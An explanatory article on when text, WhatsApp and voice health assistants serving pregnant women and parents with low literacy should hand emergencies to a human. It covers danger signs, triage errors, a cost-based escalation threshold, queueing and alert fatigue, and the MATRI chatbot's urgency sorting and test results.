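# When a Health Assistant for Low-Literacy Users Should Hand Over to a Human

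## Who uses these assistants and what escalation means

Phone-based health assistants are programs that answer health questions by text message, chat app or voice call. Some choose from replies that clinicians wrote in advance, while others write their answers with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In Africa and South Asia, many of them serve pregnant women and parents of small children. Most questions are routine, such as what to eat, when the next vaccine is due or whether a backache is normal. Occasionally someone describes an emergency and the assistant has to bring in a human, which is called escalation.

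Suppose a woman eight months pregnant, three hours by road from the nearest clinic, sends one of these services five words: "blood coming since morning help". She doesn't say how much blood there is or whether she is in pain, and a niece may have typed the message for her. A paragraph on the causes of bleeding in pregnancy could be entirely correct and still delay her by an afternoon. WHO's *Counselling for Maternal and Newborn Health Care* (2013), a handbook for health workers, lists vaginal bleeding first among the signs that should send a pregnant woman to a hospital or health centre immediately, because a bleeding woman, particularly an anaemic one, can die within hours. The right advice is therefore to leave now. It is harder to know whether she can read that advice and who else should be told about her.

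Services not designed for emergencies also encounter them. One reason, according to *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing WhatsApp health agents with simulated users, is that people tell a machine things they would hesitate to tell a person, so an emergency can come up during a routine chat.

### What users can write, read and act on

General literacy is the ability to read and write. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two thirds of them women. People who write with difficulty send short messages and spell words as they sound. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the questions sent to a maternal-health chatbot in India as short, underspecified and code-mixed (using two or more languages in one message).

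Many people who cannot write get help from someone who can. *Risk factors for stillbirth and neonatal mortality* describes a Kenyan text-message pilot that enrolled women who could not read or write only if they had a trusted person to help with messages. *Appropriation of mHealth Interventions for Maternal Health Care in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that South Africa's MomConnect service lets a woman without a phone receive her messages on an acquaintance's. The assistant may therefore be talking to someone who has not seen the symptom, and the patient may leave out anything she does not want that person to read.

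Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, and schooling doesn't guarantee it. A teacher can read every word of a leaflet without knowing that a severe headache with blurred vision, late in pregnancy, is a reason to go to hospital tonight. A user who doesn't know which detail matters has no reason to mention it. Vocabulary is another barrier. A guide for phone-line staff from The Compass for SBC lists danger signs as "body hotness" and "bleeding from private parts", which are closer to a caller's own words than "fever" or "haemorrhage". Users can also have trouble understanding the replies. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) found that users in several chatbot pilots struggled with long answers and technical medical language. The team behind one Nigerian chatbot shortened its replies and put them in plain words.

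Digital literacy is the ability to use the device and the app. In a Peruvian pilot that Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues review, every patient had a phone and data, yet several lacked the skills to use the chatbot and two relied on a carer to use it. Speech input helps some of these people. Testers in Nigeria who struggled with texting had already learned to dictate in other apps. But *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), on a menstrual-health chatbot in Pakistan, found that participants avoided voice, presumably because others nearby could overhear a question about menstruation, and typed Urdu in Latin letters mixed with English.

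### The channel and the person at the other end

SMS works on the cheapest phone and needs no internet. This still matters a lot: GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), whose figure covers low- and middle-income countries, lists handset prices, literacy and digital skills as the main barriers. WhatsApp carries voice notes, pictures and buttons, and people already know it, but it requires data and one of its rules directly affects escalation. Once a user has been silent for 24 hours, a service can send her only texts that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has already approved. Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues (2026), in *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints*, found that a Nigerian service's free-form offer to speak with a medical professional reached 0.3% of mothers whose 24 hours had run out. Voice calls require no reading, but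 people have to answer them. Adepoju and colleagues note that India's Kilkari voice service lost much of its intended reach to unanswered and short calls.

The bleeding woman's case could go to a community health worker, a nurse help desk or a clinic. A community health worker, a local worker with short training who gives basic care and refers patients, could reach her soon but cannot give her blood. A nurse help desk can question her properly. Kenya's PROMPTS, an SMS service, has trained agents on duty day and night who answer high-priority messages within a minute, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*. A clinic can treat her if it is open and has what she needs.

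An emergency service could fetch her, but much of Africa doesn't have one. *Disparities in Access to Trauma Care in Sub-Saharan Africa* cites a survey of 49 African countries in which 33 had no emergency medical service. The existing services covered 8.7% of the population, mostly in cities, and charged fees. *Use of emergency medical services in Liberia* traces similar figures to a 2017 assessment, so coverage may have grown since. Even so, most rural users can't act on the advice to "call an ambulance". WHO's handbook offers an alternative, a birth and emergency plan, which settles in advance where the woman will go, how she will get there and who will go with her. If she needed help at night and nobody answered the emergency number, a service that had recorded those answers at enrolment could send them to her.

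### Forms of escalation and levels of urgency

An assistant can escalate in four ways. It can advise the user to go to a facility urgently, transfer the conversation live to a nurse or trained agent, alert a health worker who then phones or visits, or wait to reply until an expert has checked or written the answer.

These forms of escalation differ in whether anyone ends up responsible for the patient. Handover is the part of escalation in which a named person or staffed queue receives the case and takes responsibility for it. Urgent advice alone does not include a handover, so the woman could get the right instruction without anyone at the service or the clinic knowing about her. A live transfer becomes a handover when the agent picks up, and an alert becomes one only when the community health worker acknowledges it. Holding an answer puts the question in an expert's queue, but the user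 has to wait, which is tolerable for a query about a medicine while breastfeeding and dangerous for heavy bleeding. An assistant can also combine these forms. For example, it can send urgent advice at once, since that takes no staff time, and then look for a person.

How fast to act is a matter of triage, the sorting of cases by how soon they need care. Three levels are usual, and Jha and colleagues give examples of each:

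- **Emergency now:** "Bleeding heavily since morning", or a newborn who has a fever and is not feeding.
- **Same day:** an unborn baby moving less than usual, or a red, painful breast with fever after delivery.
- **Routine:** mild back pain at 24 weeks, or a question about foods that contain iron.

Which level applies often depends on one qualifying phrase. In WHO's handbook, fever in pregnancy calls for a visit to the health centre as soon as possible, but for immediate transport if the woman is too weak to get out of bed. Abdominal pain moves up in the same way when it is severe. A five-word message tends to leave out these qualifiers.

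### Danger signs

Health systems faced this problem long before chatbots, because they also rely on people who cannot diagnose. Their solution is the danger sign, a symptom that is enough by itself to justify referral, so a health worker can refer a patient without knowing what is wrong. A training course on OppiaMobile teaches community health workers that a danger sign means a child is too ill for the worker and the family to treat at home.

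For clinics, WHO's childhood-illness chart starts with four general danger signs. The health worker asks whether the child can drink or breastfeed, vomits everything or has had convulsions, and looks to see whether the child is lethargic or unconscious. WHO's *Integrated management of childhood illness* (2014) has a longer list for community health workers, in a version for areas with much HIV or tuberculosis. It covers children from two months up to five years:

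- cough or diarrhoea for 14 days or more, fever for the last seven days or more, or blood in the stool
- convulsions, vomiting everything, or being unable to drink or feed at all
- HIV together with any other illness
- chest indrawing (the lower chest pulling in with each breath), or unusual sleepiness or unconsciousness
- swelling of both feet, or a red reading on the coloured strap that measures the upper arm for malnutrition (yellow is enough if the child has HIV)

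Any one of these means urgent referral, even if everything else on the chart is reassuring. Under the chart, the worker explains why the child must go, gives a first dose of treatment, writes a referral note, arranges transport, helps with any other obstacles, and follows up at least weekly after the child returns. A child who is sick without a danger sign is treated at home and checked after three days, then referred urgently if there is no improvement. The worker makes an ordinary referral for problems they cannot manage.

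Most of the signs come from questions to the caregiver, which an assistant can ask by text message. The rest require looking at the child. A mother can report that her child is hard to wake or has swollen feet, but recognising chest indrawing takes practice and measuring the arm requires a strap. An assistant working from messages alone can therefore check fewer signs than a community health worker, so the rule is weaker when an assistant uses it. The assistant also can't give the first dose or help with transport, so neither happens unless a person receives the case.

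### Counting the mistakes

An assistant can err in two directions. Under-triage gives a case a lower urgency than it needs, and over-triage gives it a higher one.

Veronica Kavindu, in Kenya's rural Makueni County, wrote to PROMPTS late in her second pregnancy about headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps. According to IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, the service advised her to drink more water, raise her legs, and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Someone from the service also phoned her. IDRC, a Canadian research funder, presents this as a success. But WHO's handbook lists abdominal pain, and swelling of the fingers, face and legs, as reasons to go to a health centre as soon as possible. Judged strictly by that list, the advice was under-triage. A midwife might well defend it, since swollen legs are common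 late in pregnancy, but that defence depends on clinical judgement and on asking about her face and eyesight. IDRC's short account does not mention those questions.

Over many cases, two ratios describe how a system does. Recall is the share of truly urgent cases that it escalates. Precision is the share of escalated cases that are truly urgent. Jha and colleagues tested their chatbot on 450 messages in English, Hindi and Assamese, built from 150 patient profiles to which experts had assigned an urgency level:

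| | Escalated | Treated as routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed care now or the same day | 239 | 31 | 270 |
| Did not | 24 | 156 | 180 |

Recall is 239 out of 270, or 88.5%. Precision is 239 out of 263, or 90.9%.

Both ratios ignore the level of urgency. Fourteen of the escalated emergencies got only same-day advice, which raises the number of under-triaged cases from 31 to 45. Over-triage was far more common. The system put 299 of the 450 messages at exactly the right level: 156 routine, 117 emergency and, by subtraction, 26 same-day. It escalated 108 same-day cases, so it sent the other 82 out as emergencies. A woman three hours from a clinic who is told to go now rather than today may have to travel at night on a hired motorbike. False alarms also burden the service that answers them.

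Precision also depends on how common urgent messages are, and in this test 60% of the messages needed prompt care. Among 781 real questions from users, 17 triggered a fixed reply that experts had written for risky cases, and four of those were emergency escalations. Experts reviewed all 17 and judged the four escalations appropriate. Reviewing only the flagged messages can check precision, but checking recall requires someone to read the messages treated as routine.

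### Three delays

A user who gets correct advice still has to get treatment. *Too far to walk* (Thaddeus and Maine, 1994) reviews research on the interval between the onset of an obstetric complication and its outcome. It argues that prompt, adequate treatment usually saves the woman, so the harm comes mostly from delays in deciding to seek care, reaching a facility, or receiving adequate treatment there. These delays affect one another. Distance and cost influence the decision to seek care, but people often care more about quality than cost, and a family that expects the hospital to have no staff or drugs has a reason to wait.

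Haemorrhage is the most common cause of maternal death, accounting for 27% of deaths worldwide according to *Global and regional causes of maternal deaths 2009-20*. *Haemorrhage-related maternal mortality in Bangladesh* estimates that it kills about 2,039 women a year there: 423 at home, 462 on the way to care and 1,154 in hospitals or other facilities. The place of death doesn't show which delay was responsible, since a woman who dies in hospital may have set out too late. *Factors associated with maternal mortality in Malawi* examined the delays directly. Of 94 women who died in a facility, 91 had experienced a delay in treatment there, most often a long wait, and 56 a delay in reaching it. Because the sample includes only women who reached a facility, it is weighted towards delays in treatment. *Verbal Autopsy of Maternal Deaths in Two Districts of Pakistan*, which also covers deaths at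 home, attributes 36 of 128 deaths to a late decision to seek care and 39 to a delay in receiving it.

An assistant acts most directly on the decision to seek care. It can tell a frightened family at any hour that bleeding is a reason to leave now. It can shorten the journey only if it knows of transport or reaches someone who can arrange it. It has almost no influence over treatment, except through the choice of destination. Thaddeus and Maine point out that the closest rural facility may be equipped only for basic treatment, so "go to your nearest clinic" could send a bleeding woman on a three-hour trip to a clinic that has to refer her elsewhere. Calling ahead would show whether the clinic can treat her, but an assistant that only gives advice cannot make sure anyone calls.

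The simplest check on escalation is referral completion, meaning whether a person told to seek care reaches it, but services often lack this measure. One Kenyan chatbot in the review by Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues issued 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, but no one could determine from the pilot whether any had been used.

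## How likely an emergency must be before a person is called in

A pregnant woman who is bleeding heavily has a danger sign and should leave for care, and the assistant doesn't need to estimate the odds. Most worrying messages are less clear. "Head paining since yesterday", from a woman 34 weeks pregnant, is probably an ordinary headache, but it is occasionally an early sign of pre-eclampsia, a disorder with high blood pressure that can lead to convulsions. The assistant can't measure her blood pressure, so it has to decide whether a small chance of an emergency justifies a nurse's time and perhaps a day's travel. That depends on how much harm a missed emergency would do compared with an unnecessary referral.

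### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the case is urgent. Four other quantities matter:

- m, the harm of missing an urgent case
- f, the cost of a needless trip or alarm
- c, the staff time that each handover takes
- r, the share of escalated urgent cases that reach care

If the assistant treats the message as routine, the expected cost is p·m. If it escalates, the service spends c whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the case was not urgent, and the family bears f for nothing. With probability p it was urgent, but a share 1 − r of these patients never reach care and suffer the harm anyway. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

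c + (1 − p)·f + p·(1 − r)·m < p·m

which rearranges to

**p > (c + f) / (r·m + f)**

Suppose m is 100, f is 2 and c is 1, so that one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless trips. If everyone who needs care reaches it, r is 1 and the threshold is 3/102, or 2.9%. The assistant should escalate the headache even if it is 97% sure that nothing is wrong. These values are invented, and people will disagree about them. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 500 needless trips would set m at 1,000 and get a threshold of 0.3%.

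Medicine has had a rule of this form since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For escalation, B is r·m − c, the gain from escalating an urgent case, and H is c + f, the loss from escalating a harmless one. Substituting these values gives the formula above.

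Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied the same reasoning to feverish children in rural Burkina Faso, and they note that it also covers the decision to refer. They assumed that malaria drugs kill one patient in 10,000 and that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five. If only deaths are counted, a nurse should treat once malaria is 0.3% likely. Including the price of the drug, about one euro, raised the threshold to between 1.1% and 5.4%, depending on the money value given to a life. When a disease can kill and the remedy is cheap, it is therefore correct to act even if the disease is unlikely.

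### When few people reach care

If only half of the escalated urgent cases reach care (r = 0.5), the threshold doubles to 3/52, or 5.8%. A woman whose headache has a 4% chance of being an emergency would get a handover if she lived near a good hospital but not if she lived somewhere remote. Taken literally, the rule would make handovers less likely for people who already have the worst access to care.

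The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the service must either escalate by the existing route or do nothing. At p = 4%, escalating takes about 2.9 units in staff time and needless travel. It prevents 4 units of harm if everyone reaches care but only 2 if half do, so it is worthwhile in the first case and not in the second. Fixing the route would recover the lost 2 units, which saying nothing would not do. For a case with an even chance of being urgent, raising r from 0.5 to 1 is worth 25 units, many times the cost of a trip, so a service that can pay for only a few journeys should pay for them in cases like this.

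Some of the causes of a low r can be fixed. Nanyonjo, Bagorogoza and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral*, interviewed the caregivers of children whom community health workers in Uganda had referred. Among those who had not completed the referral, 25% gave a closed facility as the main reason, 21% the distance and 12% an expected shortage of drugs. An assistant with information on which facilities were open and stocked could address the closures and the drug shortages.

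A low r hardly matters in a clear emergency, because the threshold reaches 100% only when r falls to c/m, which is 1% in this example. A woman who is bleeding heavily should get urgent advice and a handover even if most women in her position never arrive.

### Asking a nurse before sending anyone

The formula counts both staff time and a trip for every false alarm. Often a nurse can settle the matter by phone, which avoids a needless trip. This phone call is a third option, and the theory for it comes from engineering. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should reject a case, meaning that it declines to classify it. It should reject whenever the expected penalty for its own error exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example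 with two classes, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. The machine decides alone if the probability of the first class is above 80% or below 20%, and rejects anything in between.

That version treats the two possible errors as equally bad, so the band of rejected cases is centred on 50%. In health, missing an emergency is much worse than raising a false alarm, which moves the band down. If the earlier penalties apply, r is 1, and the nurse answers at once and is always right, the expected penalty is 100p for treating the message as routine, 2(1 − p) for sending urgent advice without a nurse, and 1 for asking the nurse. The expected penalty is lowest if the assistant treats the message as routine when p is below 1%, asks the nurse when p is between 1% and 50%, and sends urgent advice without asking when p is above 50%.

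Reaching a nurse takes time, though. If the wait does an emergency patient a tenth as much harm as a miss would, asking a nurse first is worthwhile only when the probability of an emergency is between about 1.1% and 8.3%. Above that range, the assistant should send the advice and find a nurse afterwards. If the wait does half as much harm as a miss, asking first isn't worthwhile at any probability.

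All of this requires a reliable estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Language models are unreliable at estimating such probabilities. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose whether to act on them or escalate to a human. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, tended to escalate until accuracy reached 91%. Without this information, most of the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

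Hotel bookings are very different from pregnancy, and the models were not told the consequences of an error at first. Telling them helped, particularly when they could also reason at length. With both, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. But a threshold of 2.9% requires the assistant to escalate unless it is more than 97% sure there is no emergency, and a model without a set threshold may not escalate even when it is far less sure. Writing the threshold into the system is safer than asking the model whether it is sure. Someone still has to check the probabilities against real cases, and distinguishing a 1% risk from a 5% one takes many cases.

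### Why most alarms are false

Nearly all the messages that a health assistant receives are routine, so its precision will probably be lower in use than in a test where most messages are urgent. The Indian chatbot that Jha and colleagues tested had a precision of 90.9%, but 60% of the test messages were urgent. It caught 88.5% of the urgent messages and raised a false alarm on 13.3% of the rest.

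Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 2% are urgent, and the assistant has the same recall and false-alarm rate. It catches 177 of the 200 urgent messages and misses 23. It also wrongly escalates about 1,307 of the 9,800 routine messages. Staff therefore receive about 1,484 cases, of which only 177 are urgent, so precision is about 12%. The assistant performs as well as before, but precision is low because routine messages outnumber urgent ones 49 to 1.

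| Share of messages that are urgent | Urgent cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,311 | 533 | 90.9% |
| 10% | 885 | 1,200 | 42% |
| 2% | 177 | 1,307 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 44 | 1,327 | 3% |

A quicker way to do this calculation is to divide recall by the false-alarm rate, which gives about 6.6. An escalation multiplies the odds that a message is urgent by that number. On the test set, the odds rose from 60:40 to about 10:1. If 2% of messages are urgent, they rise from 1:49 to roughly 1:7. With 2% urgent, perfect recall would raise precision only from 12% to 13%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 13.3% to 2% would raise it to 47%.

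With the values used above, escalation is well worthwhile even at 12% precision. Escalating the 177 urgent patients prevents 8,850 units of harm if half of them reach care, while staff time and needless trips add about 4,100. When only 0.5% of cases are urgent, the same assistant does more harm than good, because it prevents about 2,200 units and adds about 4,000.

The two rates may not hold in real use. A false-alarm rate of 13.3% would have produced roughly 100 false alarms among the 781 real questions that Jha and colleagues examined, but only 17 of those questions triggered a fixed reply. Experts wrote the routine test cases around combinations of symptoms, while real users also ask about food and vaccines, and those questions are easy to recognize as non-emergencies. The true number of false alarms is therefore probably lower than 1,307. Recall could also be lower, because people describe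 real emergencies in messier language than the test cases use.

### How false alarms delay real emergencies

The 1,484 cases average about 62 an hour over 24 hours. A nurse who spends five minutes on each can handle 12 an hour, so five nurses would fall behind by about two cases every hour. With six nurses, the standard formula for random arrivals gives an average wait of about four minutes. The 177 real emergencies alone would need only two nurses, with an average wait of well under a minute.

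Messages don't arrive evenly, however. If arrivals double for three hours in the evening, the six nurses fall behind by 52 cases an hour, and someone who writes at the end of the peak waits more than two hours. Even if the assistant correctly flags the woman with pre-eclampsia, she may have to wait behind some 150 people, most of whom are fine.

Five minutes may be generous. Hamilton reports in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* that Kenya's PROMPTS receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day and passes about 30% of them, those that are urgent or complicated, to about a dozen nurses. Even if all twelve worked every day, each would have 250 or more questions to handle, which leaves less than two minutes per question in an eight-hour shift.

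Radiology departments have the same problem with software that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled it for the US Food and Drug Administration in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. False positives join the fast queue alongside true ones, and a sick patient whom the software misses waits behind both. They still found a net gain for sick patients, largest in busy, short-staffed clinics, so sorting a queue by urgency is better than answering in order of arrival. But *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) found that software looking for certain brain conditions can substantially delay patients with other urgent conditions. A health assistant tuned to spot bleeding could similarly delay help for a pregnant woman whose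 baby has stopped moving.

One response is to make the threshold depend on how many questions are waiting for an expert. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a handover as taking up the expert's time and making everyone who comes later wait longer. The added wait grows with the backlog, so the system should hand over less when experts are busy. They tested this on medical exam questions and other material, and found that ignoring the queue led to worse results whenever experts could not keep up. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes a cruder limit, a cap on the share of cases that go to human review, which the system meets by tolerating more errors of its own.

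A backlog raises c in the threshold formula. If c goes from 1 to 10 during the evening peak, the threshold rises from 2.9% to 11.8%. A woman with a 5% risk would then get a nurse at noon but not at 8 p.m., which is hard to defend to her. The model that Saketos and colleagues use also applies the same penalty for waiting to every question in the queue. Although that is reasonable for exam questions, it is wrong for haemorrhages.

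Urgent advice uses no staff time, so c is zero and the threshold for giving advice alone is 2/102, about 2%, however long the queue is. When the nurses are overloaded, the assistant can still tell the woman to have her blood pressure checked today, put her ahead of less urgent cases, and tell her honestly how long she will wait for a call. This spares the nurses work, but her family may have to make a trip that a phone call would have made unnecessary.

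### Who pays for a needless trip

The formula adds up losses to different people, with c falling on the service, f on the family and m on the patient. A service that doesn't pay for travel could easily leave out f, which would make its threshold 1%. A family that would go without food for a day if it lost a day's wages might put f at 10, which would make its threshold 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such differences in their version of the medical threshold by including the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease.

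In Uganda in 2013, completing a referral trip cost the caregiver an average of $2.52 in cash and $2.73 in lost time, according to Nanyonjo and colleagues. Rural households earned about $126 a month, or just under $5 per working day, so one trip cost slightly more than a day's household income.

Families may still think the trip is worth the expense. Nanyonjo and colleagues asked caregivers how much they would pay to have a sick child treated at a facility of their choice, and the average answer was $8.25. This is some evidence against withholding referrals to save poor families money. But the answers varied widely and came from a hypothetical bidding game. The caregivers were also imagining a child who needed treatment, whereas the dispute is about trips that turn out to be unnecessary.

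Pregnant women in rural Tanzania accused staff at small clinics of sending them to hospital without good reason, according to *Women's experiences and views about costs of seeking malaria chemoprevention*. One 27-year-old said hospital nurses told women that the referral had wasted their time and money. She blamed the clinic's staff and wanted them to be more confident in their own skills. If an assistant keeps sending people to hospital unnecessarily, they may well blame the assistant and take its next urgent message less seriously.

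An unnecessary referral can also leave other patients worse off, so f includes more than a bus fare. In *Using Network and Complexity Theories to Understand the Functionality of Referral Systems*, staff at referral hospitals in Malawi complained that unnecessary transfers use up their supplies. One described running out of blood, so that patients who needed a transfusion had to wait for a new delivery. Another mentioned a patient admitted with constipation, whose relatives had all travelled to the hospital too and needed feeding. These interviews don't measure how often an unnecessary referral deprives someone else of treatment.

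A service that sets its thresholds by money values will let poor patients run risks that richer ones would not. Bisoffi and colleagues note that treatment thresholds for most diseases are higher in low-income countries, because the cost of treatment counts for more there. In their calculation for adults with fever, using the lower of their two values for a life, the standard malaria drug was not worth its price of two euros even when malaria was certain. Paying the family's fare avoids much of this problem, because it removes their cash cost and probably raises r as well.

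### What false alarms do to health workers

People also become less likely to act on alerts when they receive more of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, whose record system showed them more than a million reminders in three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Repeating the same reminder for the same patient also lowered acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time.

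This comparison is between clinicians, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the neglect. If they did, the remedy is to send fewer and less repetitive alerts, and changing how they look would help little. For an assistant, that would mean combining a worried mother's four messages into one alert.

Hospital wards have had similar trouble with alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts from patient monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off.

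The closest evidence to a health assistant's setting comes from Nairobi, where Penda Health's clinics use a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the alert threshold was too low, the excess alerts were immediately obvious and clinicians could start ignoring the tool. Penda settled on three colours: green needs no action, yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red shows a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. At first, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required too big a change in how clinicians record histories, so Penda relaxed the rule.

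A help-desk nurse who skips an alert would be less likely to notice the mistake than a clinician at Penda who dismisses one with the patient in the room, because the nurse has only the message. None of these studies followed help-desk nurses or community health workers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

### Is "when in doubt, refer" always safe?

For a single patient, a needless referral is nearly always better than a missed emergency. A missed emergency can kill, while a needless trip takes a day, so a cautious clinician with one patient and an empty waiting room should refer on a slight suspicion. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* reports that the US Society of Critical Care Medicine prefers over-triage to under-triage, but warns that a lot of over-triage can do harm once it overwhelms the service.

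An assistant is in that second position much more often than a clinician is, because it applies one rule to thousands of people. The service in the earlier example receives 200 urgent messages a day and catches 177. If 60% of the women it escalates reach care, 106 of those 177 do. The service could loosen its threshold enough to catch all 200, but it would also raise many more false alarms. If enough women then lost faith in its advice, or enough nurses stopped picking up, for the 60% to fall to 50%, only 100 women would reach care, fewer than before, even though the service no longer missed any emergencies.

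Nobody has measured how fast r falls as false alarms increase, so the 10-point drop is a guess, though there is some evidence that r does fall. *Integrated community case management in a peri-urban setting* found referral less acceptable to caregivers in five villages of a Ugandan district where facilities ran out of drugs or had no staff at night, and sent patients elsewhere. The caregivers complained mostly about poor facilities and about care they thought they should have received at home, and less about false alarms. Still, a family that has made one useless journey has a reason to hesitate before the next, whatever the cause.

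"Refer" also covers actions that take very different amounts of time and effort. Asking a nurse to check a woman's possibly serious headache takes a few minutes, and is justified at around a 1% risk of an emergency if a nurse is free. Telling her to travel three hours tonight requires a stronger suspicion, and a facility that is open and can treat her.

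## Sorting messages by urgency across languages and spellings

A threshold is only useful if the assistant can tell how urgent a message is, often from five or six words. Jha and colleagues describe in detail how MATRI, the Indian maternal-health assistant behind the earlier recall and precision figures, does this, including its rules, cut-offs and mistakes. MATRI answers on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. It puts each message through a series of checks and never calculates the probability of an emergency. Several of the checks can add a warning to the normal answer or replace the answer with a warning.

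### How MATRI sorts a message

MATRI first identifies whether a message concerns pregnancy, the period after birth, or a newborn, because the same complaint can need different handling at each stage. If the platform has recorded the week of pregnancy, MATRI uses that record. Otherwise it searches the message for phrases such as "months pregnant", "trimester", "since delivery" or "C-section", and defaults to pregnancy if it finds none. This default is usually reasonable because users join through antenatal care. But a woman who gives birth five weeks early could still count as pregnant until someone updates her record.

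The next step uses text patterns as rules to detect explicit danger signs. Six groups of patterns indicate an emergency: suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and signs of dangerously high blood pressure, such as a severe headache with disturbed vision. Four more groups indicate a need for same-day care: a breast infection, a baby moving less in the womb, a urinary infection with fever, and an infected wound. For example, "soaking pads" matches the bleeding rule, and "seeing spots" matches the blood pressure rule.

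Some women will mention a symptom only to say they don't have it. MATRI therefore checks the 50 characters before the matching words and cancels the match if they contain "not", "no", "never", "without" or "denies".

Many people describe an emergency without using any of the expected phrases. When no rule matches a message, MATRI compares meanings using a sentence encoder, a small language model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated sentences. MATRI translates the message into English, compares it with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms and uses the highest cosine as the score. A score of 0.50 or more makes the message an emergency, and a score from 0.30 up to 0.50 makes it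 a same-day case. "My clothes are wet with blood" may match no pattern, but it should score well against a description of heavy bleeding.

Choosing these cut-offs requires testing different values on messages whose urgency experts have already judged. Knowing how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do isn't enough, because a similarity of 0.30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of an emergency.

In an emergency, MATRI uses a keyword search to choose one of three templates, which are fixed replies that experts wrote in advance. Women in a mental-health crisis get the number of a crisis line, and women in danger at home get a domestic-violence helpline. The medical template tells the user to seek emergency care immediately and that the chatbot cannot give emergency advice, but it does not hand her over to a human. The templates were at first only in English, even for women who had written in Hindi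 or Assamese, which gave the team a reason to translate them before launch.

Every message that the earlier check hasn't marked as an emergency goes to a large language model, which writes an answer from passages in vetted guidelines. The model must put a label on the first line: one of the three kinds of emergency, same-day, or pass. The program removes the label before the user sees the reply. If the label is an emergency, the program discards the answer and sends the emergency template instead. If either the earlier check or the model labels the message same-day, the user gets a same-day template followed by the answer.

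### What the test found

In the test described earlier, MATRI escalated 88.5% of the urgent messages. It escalated 131 of 135 immediate emergencies (97%) and 108 of 135 same-day cases (80%). Fourteen of the escalated emergencies got only same-day advice, so 87% of all the emergencies received the right warning.

| Immediate emergencies | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to go now | 40 | 38 | 39 |
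| Told to go the same day | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Treated as routine | 0 | 1 | 3 |

MATRI escalated 82 of 90 urgent messages in English, 80 in Hindi and 77 in Assamese. The five-message difference between English and Assamese could easily be chance, although one would expect a lower result in Assamese because it has far fewer speakers and less text to train models on. The gap between emergencies and same-day cases is larger and makes clinical sense, because "convulsions" is hard to misread, while a urinary infection with fever can look like two ordinary complaints.

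The second check, the language model's label, produced 160 of the 263 escalations, and the first layer of rules and similarity scores produced the other 103. Even if all 103 were urgent, the first layer alone would have caught at most 38% of the urgent messages. Jha and colleagues chose rules and similarity scores for that layer because people can inspect them and predict how they will fail, but most of the escalations in the test depended on GPT-4-Turbo's label. The live service launched with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the recall of 88.5% may not carry over to the service that women are using.

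The second check may also explain some of the over-triage. The model's instructions call for an emergency label if a danger sign appears in either the user's message or the guideline passages that MATRI retrieved. A guideline page on mild swelling will often mention severe swelling too, so a model that follows these instructions literally could send a woman with puffy ankles to hospital because of a danger sign that appears only in the guideline. Jha and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but MATRI did label 82 same-day cases as emergencies.

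### Mistakes that follow from the rules

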